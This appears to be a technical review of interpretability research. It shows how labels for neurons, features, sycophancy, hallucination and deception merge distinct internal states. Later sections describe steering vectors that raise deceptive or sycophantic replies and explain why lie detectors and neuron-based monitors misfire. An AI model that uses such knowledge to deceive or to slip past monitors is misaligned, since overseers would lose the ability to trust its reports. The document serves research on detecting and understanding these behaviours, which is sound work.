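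Most features in Gemma did not qualify as semantic. Liu and Deng find that features interact most with the next attention layer when they are in the middle of the network, where Arad and colleagues found low scores for both input and output. Many features there may therefore have functions that descriptions in terms of words cannot capture, whether those descriptions are based on the feature's input or its output.

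### The "John" neuron

A neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps produce the word "John" in response to two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap, who studied the neuron in Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that an existing automated description of when it activates does not mention "John". A model that writes descriptions from passages about hacking tools and the Bible is unlikely to mention a name that Llama has not yet written.

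The neuron's write side is also easy to misread. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector w to the residual stream, but only negative activations get past the gate that controls its output, so it adds a vector in the direction of −w. A researcher who looked only at w would wrongly conclude that the neuron makes "John" less likely.

A neuron can add "John" to the output both in texts about a password tool and in texts about the Gospel. It has one effect, though its activating texts make it look like a typical case of one unit mixing unrelated concepts. Mixing in the output is rare (Shone and Dunlap put it at about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled), which supports labelling neurons by what they add. However, the label "adds John" merges the password tool with the Gospel, which a label based on input would keep apart.

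"Adds John" is a good label for predicting the effect of an ablation, because removing the neuron should make "John" less likely in both contexts, but it is a bad label for detection. Suppose a company wanted to catch users trying to crack passwords, and chose this neuron because it was active on a prompt about John the Ripper. The monitor would also flag users discussing the Bible. A label based on input would have made this problem clear, provided the describing model had seen both kinds of text.

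In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) treat a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on, and choose neurons by both what activates them and what they add. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches by keyword or similarity, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. Tigges and colleagues go further and group each neuron's uses by role, so one neuron can have several labels.

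### Features whose content changes with the context

The "John" neuron promotes the same word each time, but Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, describe features whose effect seems to depend on the text. They studied dense features, which are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, in Gemma 2 2B. These features often come in pairs that write in nearly opposite directions, so each pair covers one line in the space of internal states.

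In some pairs of middle-layer features, one feature is active over a long stretch of text and the other takes over when the topic changes. In one passage, one feature of a pair was active on facts about a casino and the other on the search for a buyer. In another passage, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. A description based on one passage, such as "facts about the casino", would be accurate there but useless in the other.

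Sun and colleagues tested this by steering Gemma towards one feature or the other while it continued a text. A language model then judged whether the continuation was closer to the passages that had activated one feature or the other. When the passages came from the same text, the judge found only 2 to 5 per cent of cases unclear for the eleven pairs with the best results. When they came from other texts, 53 to 80 per cent were unclear.

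The researchers suggest that such a pair works like a register, where the network stores which idea in the current text is active. They can't rule out that each feature has one fixed but very abstract meaning. The judge's difficulty with other texts doesn't settle this, because a continuation about a casino would resemble neither healthcare nor a press conference even if each feature meant the same thing in every text. On either reading, pooling activating passages from many texts hides what the feature does, since the describing model is given passages about casinos, healthcare and much else for a single feature. A usable description would have to give both a rule, such as "the topic now under discussion", and the text it applies to.

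Other dense features have consistent effects that have little to do with particular words. Sun and colleagues found a pair whose activity closely tracked Gemma's uncertainty about the next token. The texts that activated these features had no obvious theme, and the tokens they promoted had hardly appeared in the model's training data. Ablating the pair made the model's predictions more certain. This effect shrank when the researchers froze the scale factor in the final normalisation step, so the features seem to work partly by changing that factor. The activating texts and promoted tokens would not have revealed this role. The researchers could see it only by ablating the features and measuring the whole distribution of predictions.

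### Descriptions that are too broad

Descriptions often fail even to say accurately when a feature is active. Shone and Dunlap cite 2021 work by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which showed that explanations of neurons change with the data set the activating texts come from. In 2023, Huang and colleagues pointed out two kinds of error in natural-language explanations. An explanation lacks precision if it fits texts on which the feature or neuron is inactive, and lacks recall if it leaves out texts on which the feature or neuron is active.

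*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a description with poor precision. Neuronpedia describes one feature of Gemma-2-9B as "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". When a language model wrote a text to fit this description, with instructions for an HTML template, the feature's activation was 0. The paper's own method described the feature as references to the programming language Dart and its core library, and included several specific terms. A text written from that description activated the feature at 135.5, above the highest value recorded for it, 80.6.

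The broad description "programming" is accurate for a feature that activates on Dart code, but it merges the states that activate this feature with those for every other kind of programming. In a large dictionary, it could apply equally well to hundreds of features. A test would show that the description is too broad only if the comparison texts included other code, because "programming" would be enough to distinguish most of the activating passages from random web pages.

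The same caution applies to recent results for neurons. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. A judge using these descriptions could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, but many overly broad descriptions could also pass this test. In a harder test, they used the descriptions to predict a neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real values with these predictions recovered 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from ablation. This shows that the descriptions capture much of when the neuron fires, weighted by how much the firing matters. It doesn't test whether they capture what the neuron does, because the network's own weights still supply the vector that the neuron adds.

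### More evidence for the describing model

One remedy is to give the describing model information about what a feature does as well as when it is active. Output-centric descriptions, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues developed in 2025, do this by including the tokens that a feature promotes. How much this helps depends on the features. Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to affect the answer. A score of 0 means that it always ranked the right feature first, and guessing would give 0.5 on average.

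| Information about each feature | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Activating texts | 0.457 |
| Activating texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating texts and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus did little better than guessing when it had only the activating texts, and adding the promoted tokens hardly helped. The list of later features helped more. It orders them by how strongly the feature's output feeds each one and how often the two are active together. Even with all three kinds of evidence, Opus's ranking was far from perfect. Goel and colleagues chose the groups because the features looked alike, so the scores don't show how often ordinary descriptions mislead. They do suggest that what a feature does often becomes clear only from the later features it feeds.

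In SAEExplainer, He et al. train a language model to describe features, using feedback from the network. They insert a feature's write-side vector into the model, which produces several candidate descriptions. A second model writes texts to fit each candidate, and the researchers measure how strongly the texts activate the feature. They train the describing model to prefer candidates whose texts activated the feature over plausible candidates whose texts did not, then repeat the process once.

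They compared the result with Neuronpedia's descriptions, including versions by stronger describing models. Three of their measures were how often texts written from a description activate the feature, how well the description captures activating inputs, and how well it captures the feature's effect on the output. The last two are also known as input and output scores, but they grade descriptions, whereas Arad and colleagues' scores grade features. The results for one layer of Gemma-2-9B were as follows:

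| Source of description | Written texts activate feature | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, default | 21.0 | 62.7 | 62.7 |
| Neuronpedia, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 71.3 | 63.3 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-5 | 38.9 | 77.0 | 63.3 |
| SAEExplainer | 46.1 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

A stronger describing model nearly doubled the first measure and raised the second but barely changed the output score, as expected if the activating texts don't contain the missing information. SAEExplainer improved the output score even though its feedback concerns only activation, perhaps because it receives the write side directly. It had the highest output score in five of the six layers tested, though the stronger describing models also improved that score in some of the other layers.

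The feedback counts only the highest activation among the texts for each description, so a description that covers a small part of what activates the feature can score as well as a complete one. For example, naming particular Dart files reliably activates a Dart feature, but it could lead a reader to think the feature is active on fewer texts than it is. Using this feedback to discourage overly broad descriptions may therefore make some too narrow.

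### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders test whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the internal state it describes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the method, which was developed at Anthropic and uses two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an internal state h and writes a text z about it. The reconstructor receives only z and produces a reconstruction, ĥ. Training reduces the average squared distance between h and ĥ.

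The researchers first train both copies on summaries that Claude writes of the passages from which the states come. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for texts that lead to accurate reconstructions. They report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − m|²)

where m is the average state. An FVE of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. It was between 0.3 and 0.4 after the summaries and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

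This score penalises merging directly. If two states receive identical text, the reconstructor must produce the same vector for both. When the states are equally common, its best output is their midpoint, which leaves a squared error of one quarter of their squared distance for each. A description such as "programming" would score badly because it would give states for Dart and HTML the same reconstruction. The score also does not require a predefined list of concepts.

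But the penalty depends on distance, as it does for an SAE, so it can be small even when the lost difference affects what the network does. If the texts left out a direction accounting for 1 per cent of the variance, the FVE would fall by only 0.01, even if that direction alone determined the model's reply. An FVE of 0.7 also doesn't show which distinctions make up the missing 30 per cent.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can check the effect of a description by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the text describing its internal state at the end of that line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the text, changed related words, and rebuilt a state from both the original and the edited text. They then steered the model with the difference between the two states. The model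 stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time and sometimes gave odd results, but it shows that the text captured something the model used.

The texts have also helped researchers find faults in training. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the texts suggested that the model had learned to treat the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. However, the texts also contain false details. For example, a text for a passage about a dynasty might name a king whom the passage never mentions. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and don't rely on single statements.

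Low reconstruction error does not rule out such falsehoods, as *how robust are natural language autoencoders* shows with Qwen2.5-7B. The experimenters trained one autoencoder in the usual way and another whose initial summaries they had asked Claude to replace with false statements. After reinforcement learning, the ordinary autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.70 and the other 0.68, although 99.3 per cent of the second one's claims about the passages were implausible. Reinforcement learning also reduced the ordinary autoencoder's share of plausible claims from 21 to 7.6 per cent.

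One likely explanation is that a small part of each text carries most of the information the reconstructor uses. Even when Claude was told to invent everything, it nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An autoencoder whose initial summaries kept only the paragraph about that last word reached an FVE of 0.67. Another possibility is that the false statements vary systematically with the passage, so the reconstructor learns to use them as a code. The reconstructor could then use the texts to distinguish two states, even if a human reader inferred the wrong distinction or none.

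Reinforcement learning did remove some kinds of irrelevant material. When the experimenters added the same sentence about destroying Carthage to every initial summary, it disappeared within 100 steps, because a constant sentence takes up space without helping reconstruction. Their experiments used a small, older model and a fifth of the usual training documents. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 is more truthful, with 64 per cent of its claims about themes judged plausible, but only 28 per cent of those about people and other entities and 24 per cent of those about details. Its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of the autoencoder trained to write falsehoods about Qwen.

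## The same behaviour from different internal states: sycophancy and hallucination

To write a feature description, researchers examine internal states and find words that fit them. To apply behavioural categories, they first sort a network's replies into kinds, such as "sycophantic" and "honest", and then label each internal state with the kind of reply that followed it. Each label therefore covers every state that leads to that kind of reply, however the network produced it.

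Suppose a user writes "I believe 18 − 12 = 5" and the model agrees. The network may have computed 6 and then given more weight to the user's figure, or it may subtract badly and copy the only answer in the prompt. The label "agrees with a false claim" fits both cases because it describes only the reply, so we can't tell from the label what would change the reply. An instruction to ignore the user's opinion might help in the first case, and a calculator in the second.

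The labels "sycophancy" (a tendency to agree with or flatter the user), "hallucination" (stating a falsehood as fact) and "deception" each merge functionally distinct internal states. Researchers have tried to divide all three.

### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues studied two sycophantic behaviours and one innocent one in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025). They sorted agreement by whether the user was right:

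| | Model agrees | Model disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| User's claim is true | Genuine agreement | Incorrect disagreement |
| User's claim is false | Sycophantic agreement | Correct disagreement |

Sycophantic praise is exaggerated praise of the user, such as "You are fantastic", whether or not the answer is right. To rule out ignorance as an explanation, the researchers kept only questions that the model answered reliably when no user had offered an opinion. The right answer had to be about 2.7 times as probable as the next best and appear in at least 80 per cent of 50 samples. The questions covered arithmetic and simple facts. Some users introduced themselves as mathematics professors, so that praising them as brilliant for doing a subtraction was clearly excessive.

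The researchers computed a direction for each behaviour by taking the difference between the average internal states at the end of replies with and without it. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout. Four other models showed a similar pattern.

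Two simple properties could produce this geometry. Suppose that agreeing shifts the state by a vector a and disagreeing by −a, while giving a true answer shifts it by t and giving a false one by −t. Sycophantic agreement then shifts the state by a − t and genuine agreement by a + t. If the four combinations are equally common, the method finds directions along exactly these two vectors. When a and t are perpendicular, their cosine similarity is

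(|a|² − |t|²) / (|a|² + |t|²)

This is close to 1 in a layer where t is short, and 0 where t is as long as a. The split may therefore mean that the middle layers add information about whether the answer is true to an agreement signal that both behaviours share, and the network needn't have two separate mechanisms for agreeing. Either way, the label "agreement" merges different states.

Vennemeyer and colleagues then steered with each direction. The changes below are in percentage points, averaged over layers:

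| Model | Direction | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 |

The experimental set-up produces part of the apparent clean separation between sycophantic and genuine agreement. Because of the filter on questions, the unsteered model agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones. The researchers steered sycophantic agreement upwards and genuine agreement downwards, but a direction for agreement in general would have given similar results. Steering it upwards would make the model accept false claims, since its agreement with true ones had almost no room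 to rise, and steering it downwards would make the model reject true claims, since it already agreed with almost no false ones. The evidence that praise is separate from agreement is better, because praise could have risen when the researchers steered sycophantic agreement, and it hardly did. However, they measured praise on separate prompts, in which the model completed the phrase "you are".

A harder test used questions that invite common misconceptions, which left room for steering to raise or lower both behaviours. Before steering, 49.8 per cent of Qwen's outputs agreed with a false claim and 6.2 per cent with a true one. Steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement raised that behaviour by 2.9 points or lowered it by 4.5, depending on the sign, and changed genuine agreement by at most 0.2. Adding the direction for genuine agreement raised genuine agreement by 2.9 points and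 sycophantic agreement by 0.9. These results support the view that the two behaviours can be controlled separately to some extent, but the effects are small given that the steering was eight times as strong as in the main experiment.

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, avoided the ceiling by steering Llama-3-8B away from claims it nearly always accepted. Some were pairs of opposite opinions, such as "Cats are better than dogs" and "Dogs are better than cats", where the model agreed with whichever one the user stated. Others were established facts, such as the Earth being round. Agreement started at 93 per cent for the opinions and 96 per cent for the facts. Steering along a single direction from agreement to disagreement cut it by 89 per cent for the opinions and by 14 per cent for the facts, a difference that could not have been predicted from the model's agreement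 alone. The two groups also occupied different regions of the activation space, but the difference in topic may explain some of that, since most of the opinions concerned matters of taste.

Vennemeyer and colleagues note that they did not study some sycophantic behaviours, such as emotional validation. They also note that they had no natural benchmark for praise and used only linear methods on the residual stream. Their praise label may also need dividing. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, distinguishes praise of the person, the process and the outcome. It finds that most sycophantic praise exaggerates the quality of what the user produced, whereas the earlier experiments mainly used compliments to the user.

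### Two ways of giving in

Interchange interventions provide more direct evidence that one behaviour can have different causes. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice science questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly until the user wrote something like "I believe the answer is (B)". One layer at a time, they replaced the internal state at the last token of the prompt with the state from the run without the opinion. This began to restore the right answer at about layer 12. As a control, they swapped the letters of two options, which moved the right answer from D to B. In that case, replacing the state had almost no effect before layer 17, where the model starts to retrieve its answer. The user's opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves its answer.

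A small set of attention heads carried the user's opinion. Ablating them removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely affected accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion. Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when the questions had no lettered options. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the model's original answer and promoted another. The label "gives in to the user" describes both cases, but disabling the opinion heads might not change how the model responds to "Are you sure?" In Mistral and Gemma, the opinion signal was spread over more heads.

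How much the label merges different internal states depends on the layer. From layer 17 onwards, largely the same heads retrieved the answer, whether it had changed because of an opinion or because of a change of letters. A sycophantic "B" and a correct "B" therefore have much in common late in the network, and the important differences are in earlier layers.

### Three proposed modes of sycophancy

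In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) propose that sycophancy has at least three modes. In passive affiliation, the model agrees with the user to keep the conversation warm; in strategic ingratiation, to win approval; and in defensive conflict avoidance, to escape a confrontation. They wrote system prompts describing a person of each type and a neutral person, and had Gemma-2-9B respond in character to 948 situations involving social pressure. They recorded the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, before it replied.

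The replies were hard to tell apart. GPT-4o-mini tried to identify the system prompt behind each reply, with a fifth, anti-sycophantic prompt added as a control. It was right 57.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. It identified the control easily but averaged about 46 per cent on the three sycophantic modes. A linear probe on the internal states identified the prompt perfectly from layer 14, the earliest layer the researchers examined.

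The persona prompts alone could explain this result. The same four persona paragraphs appeared in the training and test data, and only the situations differed. By the last token, the network has already processed one of those paragraphs, so the probe could succeed by detecting any trace of which one it was. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost always produce different states, so we should expect such a trace even if the network did not use it. The probe was also trained on about 3,000 labelled examples, which the judge did not have.

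Jain and colleagues therefore wrote 80 scenarios without persona prompts, 20 for each of the three modes and 20 neutral ones. At layer 18, a new probe classified 58 of the 60 non-neutral scenarios correctly (96.7 per cent). But each mode had its own trigger: a vulnerable person seeking reassurance, a chance of promotion or status, or a hostile person threatening retaliation, so a probe that detected anger or career talk would also do well. The researchers ruled out chance by comparing their result with shuffled labels, but they did not compare it with a classifier that used only the words of the scenarios. They acknowledge that regularities in the text may explain the separation.

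If both probes had found the same three modes, the probe trained on personas should also work on the new scenarios. Applied directly at layer 18, it scored 35 per cent, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. After the researchers standardised each set of states separately to remove a constant shift caused by the persona prompts, it scored 58 per cent at layer 18 and 82 per cent at layer 22. The probe therefore learned something that applies to both sets, but this could be a theme, such as threat or reward, that the persona descriptions share with the scenarios.

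These probe results don't show whether the modes are functionally distinct, because a probe doesn't replace one state with another. Two further experiments changed the states directly. In the first, the researchers took the average shift that each persona caused relative to the neutral prompt, kept its eight main components, and added them to neutral runs at layer 18. A score of 1 means that this reproduced the persona's full effect on behaviour. In the second, they removed the main components from runs with the persona.

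| | Affiliation | Ingratiation | Conflict avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge identified the mode from the reply | 48.6% | 72.0% | 18.7% |
| Flattery in the replies (0 to 1) | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Effect reproduced by adding components (± standard deviation) | 0.86 ± 2.30 | 0.98 ± 0.34 | 0.40 ± 2.32 |
| Effect of removing components at layer 22 (0 to 1) | 0.063 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| Attention heads selective for the mode, out of 96 | 26 | 0 | 0 |

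Adding the components clearly affected behaviour, at least for ingratiation. The large standard deviations for the other two modes mean that the effect varied greatly between situations. For conflict avoidance, the average also fell from 1.53 with four components to 0.40 with eight and 0.12 with sixteen, so we can conclude little from the figure of 0.40.

Even the score of 0.98 compares a mode with neutral behaviour, not with another mode. The three average shifts point in similar directions (cosine similarities between 0.63 and 0.87), so much of what the injection reproduces may be sycophancy in general. A decisive test would insert the state from the ingratiation prompt into a run with the conflict-avoidance prompt for the same situation, and check whether the reply became more flattering. The researchers say they have not yet shown that their directions can move a prompt from one mode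 to another.

The researchers scored each removal by measuring how much it changed the next-token probabilities, subtracting the effect of removing random directions, and dividing by the effect of wiping out the layer's entire output. Because that last intervention is so drastic, a score below 7 per cent doesn't mean that behaviour changed by less than 7 per cent. They conclude that the network stores the modes redundantly. But they removed the components only at the last token, so later layers could read the persona prompt again at earlier positions. The low scores therefore don't show whether the network uses these directions.

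The results for attention heads suggest that the modes share most of their mechanisms. Of the 96 heads examined, 26 mattered at least one and a half times as much for affiliation as for the other two modes, and none was selective for ingratiation or conflict avoidance. Ablating the ten most important heads together had less than 5 per cent of the effect of ablating the whole layer.

The three modes are almost certainly functionally distinct in the strict sense, but whether they need separate labels depends on what we want to predict. The judge gave all three the maximum score for failing to correct the other person, so they can share the label "sycophantic" for predicting whether the model will correct an error. Ingratiation and conflict avoidance probably need separate labels for predicting flattery.

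Jain and colleagues also report that in Gemma, the only model they studied, neutral states were usually closest to conflict-avoidance states. They suggest that training has made conflict avoidance the model's default. But the conflict-avoidance prompt shifts the model's state only a little, so the resulting states would be closest to neutral whether or not conflict avoidance is the default. The researchers' own clustering also separated the neutral and conflict-avoidance states perfectly.

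### Hallucination with and without knowledge

"Hallucination" describes an answer that doesn't match the facts, but doesn't explain why the network gave it. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) divided these errors by whether the model knew the correct answer. They asked each question six times, and counted the model as knowing the answer if all six attempts contained it and as not knowing it if none did. They then repeated the questions the model knew after a different opening, such as an instruction to be factual, a short story about two students, or three questions with false answers. They counted a wrong answer at this stage as an error despite knowledge. Mistral, for example, correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but placed it in the Pacific after an instruction to be factual.

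Such errors occurred on 4 to 24 per cent of the questions that the models knew. The researchers added an instruction to answer factually regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected 9 to 51 per cent of these errors, depending on the model and the opening, but only 1 to 3 per cent of errors from missing knowledge. The way the questions were selected explains part of this gap, because the model had already answered each of the known questions correctly six times.

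A linear classifier trained to distinguish correct answers, errors made despite knowing the answer, and errors from missing knowledge was right only about 50 to 70 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 33 per cent. Yet the two kinds of error respond very differently to the same remedy. By contrast, a probe separated the sycophancy modes perfectly, although nobody has shown that those modes need different treatment.

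Which errors come from ignorance and which occur despite knowledge also varies between models. When two models both knew the answers, they mostly got different questions wrong, and the questions a single model got wrong changed with the opening of the prompt. A list of "hallucinations" compiled without testing the model therefore mixes the two kinds of error. Detectors that Simhi and colleagues trained on such a list were worse at finding errors despite knowledge than detectors trained on the model's own errors.

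Researchers can also use an intervention to define types of hallucination. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, asked Llama-3-8B to complete sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They then blocked attention from the subject's name to later tokens and measured how much the predictions changed. If a wrong answer depended on the name more than correct answers did on average, they called it an associated hallucination. Their example is "Chicago", which often appears near Obama's name. They called a wrong answer unassociated if it depended on the name less, as when the model guesses an obscure person's birthplace.

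Associated hallucinations resembled correct answers. Changing the internal states at the name or at the last token affected both in similar ways. This is independent evidence, because the researchers had sorted the errors by a different method, blocking attention. Detectors recognised unassociated hallucinations well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but scored only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones. The label "hallucination" therefore merges two kinds of state. It also separates associated errors from correct answers, though the network's internal states for these two barely differ. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether it is right. Unassociated errors were also far more common for obscure subjects, so a detector may partly be measuring how well known the subject is.

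### Semantic illusions and confabulations

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, October 2026) classifies errors purely by behaviour. The researchers reword a question without adding hints, and vary the instructions and sampling settings. They call an error a semantic illusion if the model answers at least one version of the question correctly, and a confabulation if it gives a confident wrong answer to every version. If the model never answers correctly but expresses doubt at least once, they count the case as uncertainty, not hallucination.

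These labels depend on how many times the question is reworded as well as on the model, and Kim and colleagues call them diagnostics rather than properties of the model. One more rewording can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but never the reverse. Labels became fairly stable after about ten rewordings. The instructions affect the labels even more. Without permission to express doubt, 36 per cent of errors were confabulations and 2 per cent were uncertainty. When the researchers added an instruction that included "If uncertain, say: I don't know", confabulations fell to 4 per cent and uncertainty rose to 32 per cent.

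The "semantic illusion" category can also include lucky guesses. The researchers checked that the rewordings didn't reveal the answer, but this doesn't rule out guessing. The fullest test without that instruction combines 30 rewordings, three instructions and five sampling settings, for a total of 450 attempts. If the attempts were independent, a model that guessed correctly 1 per cent of the time would succeed at least once with a probability of about 99 per cent. For the typical semantic illusion, only 17 per cent of rewordings produced the right answer in Gemma and 13 per cent in Llama. Again assuming independence, a model that answers a question correctly 15 per cent of the time would fail all six of Simhi and colleagues' attempts with a probability of 38 per cent, and they would then have classed the knowledge as missing.

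Although the three studies draw their lines in different places, each found that a remedy works much better on one type of error than on the other:

| Study | Remedy | Type of error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simhi and colleagues | Instruction to be factual | Despite knowledge | 9–51% corrected |
| | | Missing knowledge | 1–3% corrected |
| Cheang and colleagues | Training to refuse | Unassociated | 82% refused |
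| | | Associated | 33% refused |
| Kim and colleagues | Correction methods based on uncertainty | Semantic illusion | 29.5% of detected errors corrected |
| | | Confabulation | 3.9% of detected errors corrected |

Training a model to refuse works badly on associated hallucinations because their internal states are so similar to those behind correct answers, which the model must keep giving. For confabulations, only methods that supply outside knowledge made a clear difference, correcting about 20 per cent. These methods corrected an even larger share of semantic illusions, so their benefit isn't limited to confabulations. Given this distinction, it makes sense for a developer to try rewording the questions first, which takes little effort, and then look up the answers to those the model still gets wrong.

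The best signal for detecting a hallucination also depends on its type. Kim and colleagues compared detectors that use the model's stated confidence, its consistency over repeated answers, or its internal states. Stated confidence was best for detecting expressed uncertainty and worst for confabulations, which contain no words of doubt. Among the uncertainty signals, internal states were best for confabulations, while methods based on consistency corrected the most semantic illusions. Detectors based on uncertainty gave their highest "hallucination" scores to replies in which the model had expressed doubt. When the model was allowed to say "I don't know", these detectors missed half of the confabulations that remained.

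## What merged labels do to predictions: steering and lie detection

A prediction based on a merged label averages over the states the label covers, so it depends on how often each state occurs. If those proportions change, the prediction can fail even though the network has stayed the same. The same applies to steering and to lie detectors, which researchers often train on one kind of deception and then use on others.

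### Averages over a changing mix

Suppose a label covers several functionally distinct states. The state determines the label, so the label adds nothing for someone who already knows the state. The probability of a behaviour given the label is therefore

P(behaviour | label) = Σ P(behaviour | s) × P(s | label)

where the sum runs over the states s under the label. The first factor describes the network, if we hold the rest of the context fixed. The second factor is the share of labelled cases in which the network is in state s, and it depends on the inputs. A researcher who measures only the left-hand side gets one number that combines the two.

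Suppose state A leads to the behaviour 90 per cent of the time and state B 10 per cent of the time:

| Share of A | Calculation | Rate of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 | 74% |
| 20% | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 | 26% |

Someone who measured 74 per cent on the first mix and expected the same figure on the second would be wrong by 48 percentage points. More data from the first mix wouldn't reduce that error, because it would only make the estimate of the 74 per cent more precise.

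With two states, the error is the gap between their rates multiplied by the change in either state's share, here 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. With more states, it can't exceed the gap between the highest and lowest rates multiplied by the total share that has moved between states. The tolerance in the interventional test therefore limits the error. If the rates for any two states under a label differ by at most 0.05, no change in the mix can make the prediction wrong by more than 0.05.

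Merging can make predictions less accurate even when the mix stays fixed. In the first mix, the average is not the true rate in any single case, as with medium cholesterol. Someone who always forecasts the average, 0.74, has an average squared error of 0.192, compared with 0.090 for someone who knows the state.

Merging states under one label does not make predictions worse, whatever the mix of states, if they all lead to the behaviour equally often. If their rates differ, predictions are still just as good for someone who needs only the overall rate and can count on the mix staying the same. Merging is also harmless when the difference would not change a decision. For example, a company that stops a model whenever the risk of some behaviour exceeds 5 per cent would stop it in both A and B, so it does not need to tell them apart.

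### Steering that works backwards

Now suppose that adding a vector raises some measure of the behaviour by 1 in state A and lowers it by 0.5 in state B:

| Share of A | Calculation | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.5) | +0.7 |
| 20% | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.5) | −0.2 |

The average effect changes sign when A makes up a third of the cases. Even in the first mix, where steering seems to work well, it has the wrong effect on one input in five.

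A vector can work backwards on some inputs because it is usually an average itself. Suppose the behaviour becomes more likely along a direction a in state A and along a direction b in state B, both of length one. A researcher whose training examples are 80 per cent A might end up with v = 0.8a + 0.2b. If effects are linear, steering with v changes the behaviour in B by

v·b = 0.8 (a·b) + 0.2

If a and b are perpendicular, the vector has a weak effect of 0.2 in B. If their cosine similarity is −0.6, the vector still has an effect of 0.68 in A, but its effect in B is −0.28, opposite to the intended direction.

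Tan and colleagues found such reversals in 2024 when they measured the effect of steering vectors on each test input separately. The effect varied widely between inputs, and for some behaviours it was the opposite of what was intended on nearly half of them. In 2025, Braun and colleagues tested vectors built from seven types of prompt. All seven types worked on average but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs. Steering was more effective when the differences between the positive and negative training examples pointed in similar directions, as one would expect if the unreliable vectors average over several directions.

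The mix of cases in a test set can also change the size of an effect without changing its sign. In Buchan's steering experiment, agreement fell by about 83 percentage points for opinions and 13 for established facts. A test set with 80 per cent opinions and 20 per cent established facts would show an average fall of about 69 points, and one with the reverse proportions would show a fall of about 27. Both figures would be correct measurements of the effect on "agreement".

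"Deception" covers both lies that a model tells on instruction and lies that it tells because the situation gives it a reason to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each prompt contained a scenario, a true fact and a question about it. The instructed prompts included an order to be honest or to deceive, either by making something up (fabrication) or by leaving something out (omission). The spontaneous prompts included only an incentive to deceive. Luikham computed directions from each setting and steered with them in both, while a judge model scored the replies for deception from 0 to 100:

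| Prompts | Without steering | Adding the instructed direction | Adding the spontaneous direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous, fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| Spontaneous, omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Instructed to be honest, fabrication | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
| Instructed to be honest, omission | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

Both directions increased deception in both settings, so the shared label is useful here. But the size of the effect was hard to predict from the label. The two omission directions had almost the same effect on the honest prompts, while the fabrication direction from instructed lies was more than three times as strong as the one from spontaneous lies.

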